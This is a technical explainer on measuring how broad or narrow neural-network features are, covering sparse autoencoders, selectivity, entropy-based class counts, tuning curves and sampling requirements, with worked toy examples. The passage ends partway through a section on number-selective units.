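# Global and narrow features in trained neural networks: how to measure a feature's breadth

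## What it means for a feature to be global or narrow

A trained neural network represents many properties of its input, which researchers call features. Features differ in breadth. In a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, a global feature may track the thickness of the pen stroke. It is active on every image because every digit has a stroke of some thickness. A narrow feature, which some papers would call local or hyperlocal, may respond to the short crossbar that some people draw through a seven. It is zero on every image except those of crossed sevens.

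The distinction between global and narrow features is older than the tools researchers now use to study it. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), which introduced a digit classifier built from small groups of neurons, separated stroke thickness, skew and width from variation specific to one digit, such as the length of a 2's tail. In *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025) make a similar division between "global" and "class-specific" features in a network that generates digits. Their class-specific examples include the size of the lower loop, which 3, 5 and 8 share. Breadth is therefore a matter of degree, since a feature can apply to one digit, several or all ten.

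### Activations, directions and superposition

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers. The obvious place to look for a feature is a single neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features among directions in the activation space, where a direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons. They model the activation vector x as a sum:

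x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present. The feature is active, or fires, on inputs where fᵢ(x) is above zero. The sum is a simplification, since some features vary around a circle or over a surface instead of along a line, but most measurements of breadth start from it.

A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. In an example from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a layer with a single number h stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that f₁ is on, a negative h means that f₂ is on, and zero means that neither is. This rule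 fails only when both features are on, because they cancel. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, each feature scores 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 when p is 1% and 0 when p is 50%.

Breadth already matters in this example. Two rare features can share a dimension because they are seldom active on the same input. A feature that is active on every input always interferes with the features that overlap it, so if f₁ were such a feature, the same rule would miss f₂ every time f₂ fired. A different rule could subtract f₁ as a constant, but only if f₁ never varied in strength, and stroke thickness does vary.

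### Sparse autoencoders

In the example above the directions are known in advance. In a trained network nobody knows them, and researchers have to estimate them from activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller piece of machinery that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units out of many. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the encoder computes

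fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

for each unit i. It subtracts an offset b_d from the activation vector, takes a weighted sum with the weights in Wₑ, adds another offset bₑ, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The columns of W_d are the directions dᵢ from the sum above. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over a large sample of activations:

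‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without it, the encoder could invent sparse labels that fail to preserve the original activation. The sum on the right is the L1 penalty, which increases with the units' activity and is scaled by λ. A unit lowers the loss on a given input only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as competition for a limited budget. A unit that fires on every input adds to the penalty every time, so it has to improve the reconstruction on nearly every input to justify that penalty. Later designs control activity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each unit.

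The researcher chooses the dictionary width, which is the number of units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets it as a multiple of the number of dimensions in the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 units for one layer of 512 neurons. The width determines which features get their own unit, and rare features tend to need a wide dictionary.

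Each unit of the autoencoder is a latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses "latent" for the learned component, encoder and decoder weights together, and "feature" for the property of the model that the component may capture. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, including *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). The distinction matters when measuring breadth because a latent can have a different breadth from the feature behind it. A latent may look narrow because it covers only a fragment of a broad feature, or it may merge two features. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the activation data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

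### Where a feature fires and what it changes

Firing breadth is the range of inputs, classes or values on which a feature is active. The simplest measure is activation density, the fraction of inputs for which fᵢ(x) is above zero. For a language model, the inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the data have class labels, researchers can also measure how many classes activate a feature, using scores such as the selectivity index. *ClasSAE* (2026) distinguishes specialist units, which belong to about one class, from generalist units, which many classes share.

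A feature's density depends on the inputs used to measure it. Crossed sevens are common in continental European handwriting but unusual in American handwriting, so the same network's crossbar feature would have a higher density on German postcodes than on American ones.

Effect breadth is the range of outputs that change when someone removes or amplifies the feature. One can remove, or ablate, a feature by subtracting its term in the sum, fᵢ(x)dᵢ, from the activation vector, then run the remaining layers and compare the new output with the old one. The output is a score for each class in a classifier, and a probability for every possible next token (the output distribution) in a language model.

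The two kinds of breadth can differ because they depend on different components. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each latent as having two parts. Its encoder weights read the activation vector and determine whether the latent fires, and its decoder direction is what it writes back when it fires. Later layers then determine which outputs depend on what the latent wrote. A latent that fires on a wide range of inputs therefore need not affect a wide range of outputs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, make a related distinction between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input text, and output features, which have an understandable effect on the output text. This distinction concerns a feature's role, though, and a feature in either role can be broad or narrow.

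Four combinations are possible.

A feature can be broad both in when it is active and in what it affects. In the digit generator of Sangari Abiz and colleagues, the thickness dimension is active for all ten digits, and increasing it thickens whichever digit the network is generating.

A feature can be active on many inputs but affect few outputs. For example, a digit classifier could track stroke thickness on every image but use it only to decide between a 3 and an 8. A thick pen can close the gaps that distinguish the two, so the network might use thickness to adjust their scores without changing the scores of the other eight digits.

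A feature can be narrow both in the inputs it fires on and in the outputs it affects. For example, the crossbar feature fires on crossed sevens. If it only adds evidence for a seven, removing it lowers the score for 7 on those images and changes no other score.

A feature can fire on few inputs and still have a broad effect on the output. Imagine a feature in a language model that fires only on requests to answer in French. Such requests are a tiny share of all text, but when one appears, the feature raises the probability of thousands of French tokens and lowers that of thousands of English ones, which changes the whole output distribution. Another example involves the massive activations described in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In Llama models, these occur mainly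 at the marker that opens a text, and the latents that help reconstruct them fire almost nowhere else. Attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, concentrates on such positions, so a change there can affect the predictions for everything that follows.

A claim about effect breadth is ambiguous unless we specify whether it refers to a single input or to many inputs pooled together. Hoang and colleagues separate value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as facts about Paris, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the context supplies. For example, a pointer-like feature might help a model copy a word from earlier in the text. It may raise the probability of only one word on any one text, but of a thousand different words over a thousand texts, so its effect is narrow on each input but broad across all of them.

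### Universal, local, abstract

Several terms from neighbouring fields sound like claims about breadth, and "universal" is the most confusing. It can describe a feature that is active for, or affects, all of a network's outputs, but in this literature it more often describes a feature that recurs in separately trained models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses the second sense and examines the universality hypothesis, which holds that different models converge towards similar representations of concepts. The two senses are independent. If every digit classifier learned a crossbar detector, that feature would be universal across models but still narrow within each one.

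"Global" and "local" are also used for explanations. A global explanation describes how a whole model behaves, while a local explanation accounts for one prediction. The widely used methods LIME and SHAP give local explanations by scoring the parts of an input by their influence on the result. A global explanation of the digit classifier would have to include its narrow features, and a local explanation of a single image could cite stroke thickness, which is a global feature. In work on images, "local" can also refer to position in the picture. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) calls a feature non-local when the parts of the picture that drive it do not match the patch where it fires. Such a feature can still be narrow, responding to only one class of picture.

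A feature's breadth is also distinct from how abstract it is. A feature for a contradiction between two witness statements would be highly abstract but would almost never fire on ordinary text. Hoang and colleagues point to a feature in a public collection that marks the token after a punctuation mark, which is very concrete and could fire in nearly every paragraph. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one latent for bird photographs that aligns with gull-like species and another that aligns with a marking on the head and throat found in many unrelated species. The marking is a plain visual detail, but its latent spans more varied classes than the gull latent does.

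### Why breadth matters

Most scores for a dictionary are averages over inputs, so they give a rare feature almost no weight. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and the dictionary misses it completely, doubling the reconstruction error on those tokens. The average error then rises by one part in 100,000, which is too little to notice. In the two-feature example, the score of 0.99 at p = 1% likewise looks excellent, although the reading rule fails every time the two features occur together.

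Averages also weight by size. The standard reconstruction score reports the share of variance, the total squared variation in the activations, that the dictionary leaves unexplained. Delisle and Tan split this score into the part along the single direction of greatest variance and the part in all other directions:

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

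where w is the fraction of all variance that lies along the dominant direction. If w is 99% and the dictionary rebuilds that direction perfectly, it can miss 30% of the variance everywhere else and still report only 0.3% unexplained. A feature that is both rare and small is doubly hidden.

Breadth also determines how widely an edit affects the model. Engineers steer a model by suppressing or amplifying chosen features, which they often select by looking at the inputs that activate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that this search is observational while steering is an intervention, so a stronger signal in the search need not mean a larger effect after the edit. Anyone who checked only how seldom the French-request feature fires would think it a safe target. Dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, pose the opposite problem,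 because ablating one changes the model's internal state on all of those tokens, whatever the purpose of the edit.

The number of inputs an edit changes also depends on the type of edit. Ablating the crossbar feature does not change images without a crossbar, because there is nothing to subtract. Amplification can change inputs on which the feature was inactive. The steering formula of Arad and colleagues multiplies the largest latent activation on the prompt by a chosen factor and adds the result to the chosen latent, whether or not that latent was active. Applying this kind of edit to every input makes even the narrowest feature active on all of them.

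## Measuring how many classes a feature responds to

Class labels give a simple way to measure firing breadth. A researcher runs a labelled set of images through the network, records the feature's activation on each image and compares the classes. Several scores summarise that comparison, and they can disagree about the same feature. To see how, take a test set in which the ten digits are equally common, and four made-up features:

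- A has an activation of 1 on every image.
- B has an activation of 2 on every 7 and zero on every other digit.
- C has an activation of 1 on every 3 and every 8, and zero elsewhere.
- D has an activation of 5 on 2% of the 7s and zero on everything else.

D could be the crossbar feature, in a test set where one seven in fifty has a crossbar.

### Scores that summarise a feature's firing

Activation density is 100% for A, 10% for B, 20% for C and 0.2% for D. It is computed without labels, so it contains no information about classes. A feature that fired on a random 10% of the images would have the same density as B.

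The selectivity index does use labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience to study image classifiers. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, then computed

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is the highest class mean and μrest is the mean across all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same mean and 1 if only one class activates the unit. A scores 0, while B and D both score 1. For C, μmax is 1 and μrest is 1/9, because one of the nine other classes has a mean of 1, so the index is (8/9)/(10/9) = 0.8. A unit that never fires also gets 0 by convention, which makes a dead unit look like A.

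Because μrest averages nine classes into one number, the index doesn't depend on how the remaining activity is spread among them. Suppose a feature E has a mean of 1 on the 3s and 1/9 on each of the other nine digits. Like C, it has a μrest of 1/9 and an index of 0.8, although E responds to all ten digits and C to only two.

The effective number of classes distinguishes C from E. Dividing each class mean by the sum of all ten gives the shares p₀ to p₉. The effective number is exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of these shares. C has two shares of 1/2, so its effective number is 2. E has one share of 1/2 and nine of 1/18, which gives 6. The effective number is 10 for A and 1 for both B and D. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) uses an entropy of this kind to describe latents on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000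 classes.

An effective number treats every pair of classes as equally different. Sangari Abiz and colleagues trained the digit generator described earlier so that images of one class would use the same dimensions. On clothing, they found that boots, sandals and sneakers shared more active dimensions with one another than with classes from other categories. A dimension active only for those three would have an effective number of 3, and so would one active only for sandals, coats and bags. *Selective remapping* therefore also uses the standard deviation of the classes' index numbers as a clue to how far apart the classes are in meaning. This works only if related classes have neighbouring index numbers, as they often do in ImageNet.

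Both the index and the effective number can also underrate a feature whose strength varies by class. Suppose a feature's activation is 1.0 on every 0, 1.1 on every 1, and so on up to 1.9 on every 9. Its selectivity is 0.15 and its effective number is 9.8, so it looks almost as unselective as A. Yet its activation identifies the digit exactly, which provides 3.3 bits of information, whereas B only distinguishes 7s from everything else, which gives 0.47 bits. A tuning curve, which plots activation against an ordered quantity, describes such a feature better. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and repeated their analyses with mutual information, the number of bits that a unit's activation provides about the class. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, batch normalization (a step that rescales activations during training) lowered the units' selectivity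 but raised their mutual information, so a drop in the index does not have to mean that units hold less information about classes.

Neuroscientists also use lifetime sparseness, which they compute from a cell's responses r to n different stimuli:

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 if the cell responds equally to every stimulus and 1 if it responds to only one. For a feature that is either off or on at one fixed strength, the fraction in the numerator equals the density, so with many images S is close to 1 − density. When strength varies, S depends on both how often the feature is active and how much its strength varies. For example, S is about 0.5 for a feature that is active on every image with exponentially distributed strengths, and also for one that is on at constant strength for half the images and off for the rest.

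The last group of scores measures how well the feature detects one class. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that occur on images of that class. Recall is the share of the class's images on which the feature fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The table gives these scores for each feature's best class, along with lifetime sparseness computed over individual images.

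| Feature | Density | Selectivity | Effective classes | Lifetime sparseness | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every digit | 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| B: every 7 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: every 3 and 8 | 20% | 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| D: 2% of 7s | 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

### Regions smaller than a class

B and D have the same selectivity and the same effective number of classes. Both scores compare classes with one another, and both features fire only on 7s. Of the three scores that people usually report for firing breadth, only density separates B from D. Recall and lifetime sparseness also separate them, because they too depend on how many images activate the feature. (If one computes lifetime sparseness over the ten class means instead of the individual images, B and D both score 1 and the difference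 disappears.)

We can't tell from these numbers what D's images have in common. If D fired on a random 2% of the 7s, every entry in its row would stay the same, because class labels don't distinguish between images in the same class. Telling a crossbar detector from noise requires looking at the images or labeling the crossbars.

In a test set with one class of fish, a latent for fins can look just like a latent for fish on the selectivity index. Latents for parts of objects are common enough for this to matter. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows latents that respond to the fins of fish, the stairs in pictures of churches, and the ears and snouts of dogs. Class averages have the same limitation. *SALVE* (2025) plots each latent's average activation by class for two image classifiers and finds a strong class-specific pattern in both, but an average of 0.1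 could come from an activation of 0.1 on every image or from 5 on one image in fifty. *SALVE* also maps where in a picture a latent responds, for example on a church building or a spaniel, which can show which part of a class the latent covers.

### Units and latents as class detectors

Researchers disagreed about whether single neurons (units) in image classifiers were object detectors. Some called a unit a detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared that test with several others on 5,210 units from AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. The 60-image test and the selectivity index both gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Even the most selective units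 missed much of their class, fired on many images from other classes, or did both. Units that earlier work had called object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, had the same problems.

When there are many classes, a feature can have a high index and still detect its top class poorly. An index of 0.9 means that the top class has 19 times the mean activation of the others. If the classes are equally common, the top class accounts for 68% of the feature's total activation with ten classes, but under 2% with 1,000. A feature that responds equally to 100 of 1,000 classes still has an index of 0.82.

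Precision also depends on how rare the class is. AlexNet's correctly classified photographs average about 722 for each of its 1,000 classes. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of the images in one class and 1% of all the others. It fires on about 650 images of its class and about 7,200 others, so its precision is 8%. With ten equally common classes, the same rates would give a precision of 91%. Gale and colleagues also used informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0.89 in both cases, which makes data sets easier to compare, but it can be high even when most firings are wrong.

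Latents can score higher than these neurons, at least on an easier test. Hindupur and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 200 latents, on the vision model DINOv2, using images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each image produces 261 tokens, most of them for small patches of the picture, and the training covered about 200 million tokens over 50 passes through the data. The researchers then computed the F1 of the five latents that best detected each class. SpaDE, an autoencoder they designed, had latents with a perfect F1 of 1 for four of the ten classes: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. The best scores of the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders varied from class to class.

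The researchers attribute these differences to the shape of the region in which a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and no such boundary can isolate a class that lies in the middle of several others. A SpaDE latent has a learned location and fires when an activation vector is close to that location relative to the other latents' locations. To test this explanation, the researchers made six clusters of points in a plane, three close to the centre and three farther out. On an outer cluster, which a straight line can separate from the rest, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1. On an inner cluster they stayed below about 0.5, while SpaDE reached 1 on both. A low F1 can therefore result from the design of the autoencoder, even when the network represents the class clearly.

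The perfect F1 scores may also make latents look narrower than they are, because Imagenette contains only one breed of dog and one species of fish. A latent for dogs in general would get an F1 of 1 on English springers, but it would be a poor springer detector on the full ImageNet, which has more than a hundred breeds. Class labels can therefore hide that a latent responds to a category broader than the class, as well as that it responds to only part of the class. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE can produce overly specialised latents if the sparsity setting is too aggressive.

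### Training latents to belong to classes

If the classes are known in advance, a researcher can also build them into the dictionary. *ClasSAE*, which sorts latents into specialists and generalists, does this using a table with a row for each latent and a column for each class. An entry near 1 links the latent to the class, and an entry near 0 does not. Training adjusts the table and the autoencoder together. The entries in a row add up to that latent's budget, and the budgets add up to a fixed total, so a latent can link to many classes only if others link to fewer.

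For an image of class c, the method computes the share of active latents that are linked to c. Training raises this share for the true class relative to the other classes by changing the table so that the links match how the latents fire, and by changing the encoder so that images activate latents with the right links. The score ignores how strongly latents fire, because otherwise one large activation could dominate. It works like precision rather than recall, so a class can have 40 linked latents even if each image activates only eight of them. A latent like D, which fires on a small part of one class, therefore fits the objective well.

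The experiments used ImageNet and CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, and most dictionaries were set to use about 380 of them per image. The researchers trained every design five times and, as a control, trained ClasSAE on randomly permuted labels. BatchTopK, one of the ordinary designs in the comparison, keeps the largest activations across a batch of images instead of a fixed number per image.

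| Dictionary | Variance explained | Alive latents | F1 of class lists | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 71% | 0.35 | 0.2% |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 89.9% | 67% | 0.68 | 76.0% |
| ClasSAE | 93.4% | 100% | 0.81 | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE Hard | 91.0% | 100% | 0.85 | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE with L1 penalty | 86.4% | 100% | 0.80 | 79.9% |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 52% | 0.01 | 0.1% |

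The F1 in this table measures whether the list of classes linked to a latent during training matches a list computed from new images, unlike the per-class F1 of Hindupur and colleagues. It collapses when the labels are shuffled, which is good evidence that the links reflect the real classes. Reconstruction is worse when latents are aligned with classes, since ClasSAE leaves 6.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK.

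To classify an image, the researchers added up the links of its active latents and chose the class with the highest total. For the ordinary dictionaries, they computed the links after training. The standard L1 dictionary did slightly better on this test than the main version of ClasSAE, so a large part of the class structure can arise without labels. BatchTopK's 0.2% is harder to interpret because its reconstruction retains nearly all the variance. The class information is probably there, but adding up the links doesn't recover it.

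ClasSAE's results reveal little about how broad a network's features naturally are, because ClasSAE fixes the total budget at an average of 40 classes per latent. The budgets of individual latents are more informative. In a demonstration on another vision model, DINOv3, a latent with a budget of 1 picked out a Siamese cat more sharply than a latent with a budget of 8.

The mathematics behind the table shows the difference between B and D again. *ClasSAE* relates its links to pointwise mutual information:

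PMI = log(firing rate within the class / firing rate over all images)

The PMI is log(1/0.1) for B and log(0.02/0.002) for D. Both equal log 10, so the PMI does not distinguish them. The paper proves that, in an idealised case with a fixed encoder, the best table links a latent to a class only if the latent's firing rate within the class exceeds a cutoff that is the same for all latents. With a cutoff of 5%, B would keep its link and D would lose it. The researchers did not see rare latents lose their links in practice, and say they are not sure why.

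### Unequal classes, thresholds and top examples

All the scores for A to D assume equally common classes. Suppose instead that a test set has 900 images of 3s and 100 of 8s, and that C fires on all of them with a strength of 1. Computing the effective number from total activation gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a result of 1.4. Computing it from class means gives two equal shares and a result of 2. Means are better for measuring a feature's preference between classes, and totals are better for describing what it will respond to in that data set.

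The selectivity index also has two versions. Morcos and colleagues compute μrest by averaging the mean activations of the other classes, whereas Gale and colleagues average over all images outside the top class. The two versions agree if the classes are equally common; otherwise, the second gives more weight to the more common classes.

The firing threshold can matter even more. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on every image of a 7 and 0.01 on 30% of the other images. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the latent's density is 37%, its precision is 0.27 and its F1 is 0.43. With a threshold of 0.1, its density falls to 10% and its F1 rises to 1. Its selectivity index is above 0.99 either way, because the faint activations hardly change the means. Hindupur and colleagues used a threshold of one millionth in their synthetic experiments, which counts practically every positive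 activation. Gale and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave each unit its highest informedness. This kind of search can overstate a unit's informedness unless the researcher checks the chosen threshold on new images.

Judging a latent from its strongest examples amounts to setting the threshold very high. In the study of AlexNet, the 60 strongest images are less than 0.01% of the photographs. Even if all 60 belong to one class of 722 images, they establish a recall of only 8%, and they don't show how the unit behaves at lower activations. Entropy computed over the strongest examples has the same problem. It can be zero, which suggests that the latent responds to a single class, even when it fires weakly on hundreds of others.

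For a very rare feature the error can go the other way. In a test set of 10,000 digits, D fires on only 20 images, all of them 7s, so its "top 60" includes 40 images on which it is silent. If those 40 are chosen at random from the silent images, about 4 of them will also be 7s, which gives D a precision of about 24/60, or 0.4. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports a discrepancy that this could help explain. In networks trained under pressure to raise or lower the selectivity of their units, precision mostly moved with the index, but the relationship weakened in one network under strong pressure towards selectivity. The paper suggests that sparse activation can maximise the index without maximising precision.

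A more informative check is to sample examples from the whole range of activations, including zero, and to report the density alongside any class score.

### Comparing with chance

A class score is hard to interpret without knowing what a feature with no class preference would score. Suppose a latent fires on only two images, drawn at random from ten equally common classes. There is a 10% chance that both images belong to the same class, which would give the latent a selectivity of 1. Among 10,000 such latents, about 1,000 would get this score by chance. Researchers can measure this effect by shuffling the class labels among the images, leaving the activations unchanged, and recomputing the scores.

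Shuffling the labels tests whether a latent's firing is related to class, but not whether the network learned that relationship. To test that, researchers can apply the same method to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. For each of several Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained sparse autoencoders on the original network and on several randomised versions. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in another they kept the learned token embeddings, and the third was the network before any training. They also included a control in which the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

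To score each latent, a large language model wrote an explanation of it and then used that explanation to judge which marked tokens had activated the latent. The scores covered a sample of 100 latents per autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for the randomised versions of small models, with a smaller gap in large ones.

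Random networks can have latents that are easy to explain, even though the networks have learned nothing. The same word always enters the network as the same vector, and random weights can transform that vector without erasing the difference between words, so an autoencoder can still find a narrow latent that fires on one word.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured breadth. They treated each distinct token as a class and computed the entropy of a latent's total activation over tokens. In the trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer, so later latents responded to more varied tokens. In the randomised models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. The measure uses only each latent's strongest examples, so it may miss weaker firings on other tokens. Even so, the result is a warning against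 treating narrowness as a sign of quality, because single-token latents appeared in this experiment without any training.

Random baselines would be useful for image models too. Photographs of different classes differ in colour and texture, so even a random network may have units that prefer some classes. A high F1 is stronger evidence of learning if the same autoencoder scores much lower on a randomised network.

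### How many samples a rare feature needs

The narrower a feature is, the more data it takes to observe it at all. If a feature fires on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it stays silent on n independent inputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For a 95% chance that a feature fires at least once, e^(−np) must be 0.05 or less. Since ln 20 is about 3, this takes about 3/p inputs. D, with p = 0.002, needs 1,500 images. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 needs 300,000 tokens, and one that fires on one token in ten million needs 30 million.

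One firing is enough to show that a latent is alive, but not to measure its breadth, because any latent that has fired exactly once has a selectivity of 1 and an effective number of 1. If 5% of a latent's firings fall outside its main class, the same arithmetic shows that it takes about 60 firings to have a 95% chance of observing at least one of them. For a latent as rare as D, that takes about 30,000 images. If a latent has fired m times, always on one class, then at 95% confidence no more than about 3/m of its firings fall outside that class.

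These figures assume independent inputs, but tokens from the same image or document are not independent. The Imagenette experiment has about 3.9 million distinct tokens but only 15,000 images. A latent for an object that appears in three of those images might fire on dozens of tokens but would still provide only three independent observations.

*ClasSAE* counts a latent as dead if it fires on no image in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images, or 50 per class. A latent that fires on 2% of the images in one class, and on no others, would fire on one validation image on average, but it has a probability of about e^(−1), or 37%, of never firing. Some of the 29% of BatchTopK latents that never fired may therefore fire rarely instead of being dead, and the narrowest latents are the most likely to be misclassified.

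## Measuring what range of values a feature responds to

The selectivity index and the effective number of classes treat any two classes as equally different, but numbers have an order and distances between them. A feature that fires on 36 and 37 covers a much smaller interval than one that fires on 36 and 90, although both respond to exactly two values.

The basic tool for numbers is the tuning curve, which plots a feature's mean activation against the value. Researchers usually describe the curve with four quantities:

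- The peak is the value where the curve is highest, also known as the preferred value.
- The width at half maximum is the length of the stretch around the peak where the curve stays at or above half its greatest height.
- The span is the distance from the lowest value that activates the feature to the highest.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the values, with each value weighted by the feature's activation on it.

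To compute the spread, let m(v) be the mean activation at value v, and divide each m(v) by the sum of them all to get shares p(v). The centre of the feature's activity is μ = Σ p(v)·v, and

spread = √( Σ p(v)·(v − μ)² )

### Three features on the integers 0 to 99

Suppose a test set contains every integer from 0 to 99 equally often, and take three new made-up features:

- E has an activation equal to the number itself, so it rises steadily from 0 to 99.
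- F has an activation of 1 on the numbers 32 to 41 and zero elsewhere.
- G has an activation of 1 on every number that ends in 5 and zero elsewhere.

The table counts widths and spans in integers, including both ends.

| Feature | Density | Effective number of values | Width at half maximum | Span | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: rises steadily | 99% | 82 | 50 | 99 | 23.4 |
| F: 32 to 41 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
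| G: ends in 5 | 10% | 10 | 1 per peak | 91 | 28.7 |

F and G have the same density and entropy, and therefore the same effective number of values, because shuffling the integers can turn F into G and neither score depends on their order. The spread does depend on order, so it distinguishes F, which is narrow, from G, which is scattered over the whole range. It is 2.9 for F and 28.7 for G, almost the same as the 28.9 of a feature that responds equally to all 100 integers.

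Width at half maximum also uses distance, but it works well only for curves with a single hump. G's curve falls to zero on both sides of every peak, so each peak is one integer wide and G looks narrower than F. The spread is nearly the same for G and for a feature that fires on everything, although their densities clearly differ. It is also sensitive to faint activity far from the peak. If F also had an activation of 0.01 on each of the other 90 numbers, its spread would rise from 2.9 to 9.9, while its width at half maximum would still be 10.

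E has no preferred value in the usual sense. Its peak is at 99 only because the test stops there. If the test went up to 199, the peak would move to 199 and the width at half maximum would double to 100. A peak at the edge of the tested range may therefore only reflect where the test stops.

Whether G is broad also depends on the distance one chooses. On the number line its values lie far apart, but on a dial with ten positions, one for each last digit, they all fall on the same position. A standard measure for such periodic features is

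R = | Σ p(v)·e^(2πiv/T) |

where T is the period. It places each value on a circle of circumference T and measures how far the activity gathers on one side. R is 1 if all the activity falls at one point and 0 if it balances out around the circle. With T = 10, R is 1 for G and 0 for F, because F's ten numbers include every last digit once. With T = 100, so that the circle covers the whole range, R is 0.98 for F and 0 for G. Computing R for several periods can reveal a pattern that the ordinary spread hides.

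### Bins and uneven data

With real-valued data, or few examples of each number, researchers group the values into bins before they plot the curve. With bins of ten, F's curve would have a height of 0.8 for the 30s and 0.2 for the 40s, which is roughly right. But G's curve would be flat at 0.1, like that of a feature that responds weakly to everything, because every bin contains exactly one number that ends in 5. The bin width is also the narrowest range that one can measure, so a feature that fires only on 37 would appear to cover all the 30s.

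When some values appear in the data more often than others, the choice between total and mean activations matters, as it does with unequal classes. If the numbers below 50 appear nine times as often as the others, shares computed from E's total activation put the centre of its activity at 44 instead of 66. Mean activations, which the definition above uses, keep the centre at 66, but they give a value with three examples as much weight as a value with three thousand. If the activations on those three examples happen to be unusually strong, the curve will have a false peak.

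Bins with equal numbers of examples reduce this noise, but they differ in width. If half the examples are spread evenly over the integers 0 to 9 and the other half evenly over 10 to 99, then five of ten such bins would cover two integers each, and the other five would cover 18 each. A feature that fills two bins could therefore cover as few as four integers or as many as 36.

### Number-selective units in image networks

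Tuning curves came to the study of artificial networks from research on animal brains, where some neurons respond most strongly to a particular number of objects. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They showed it 336 pictures of dots, seven for each combination of 16 numbers from 1 to 30 and three styles. In one style the dots varied in size and spacing, in another their total area and density stayed constant, and in the third the shapes varied inside a constant outline.

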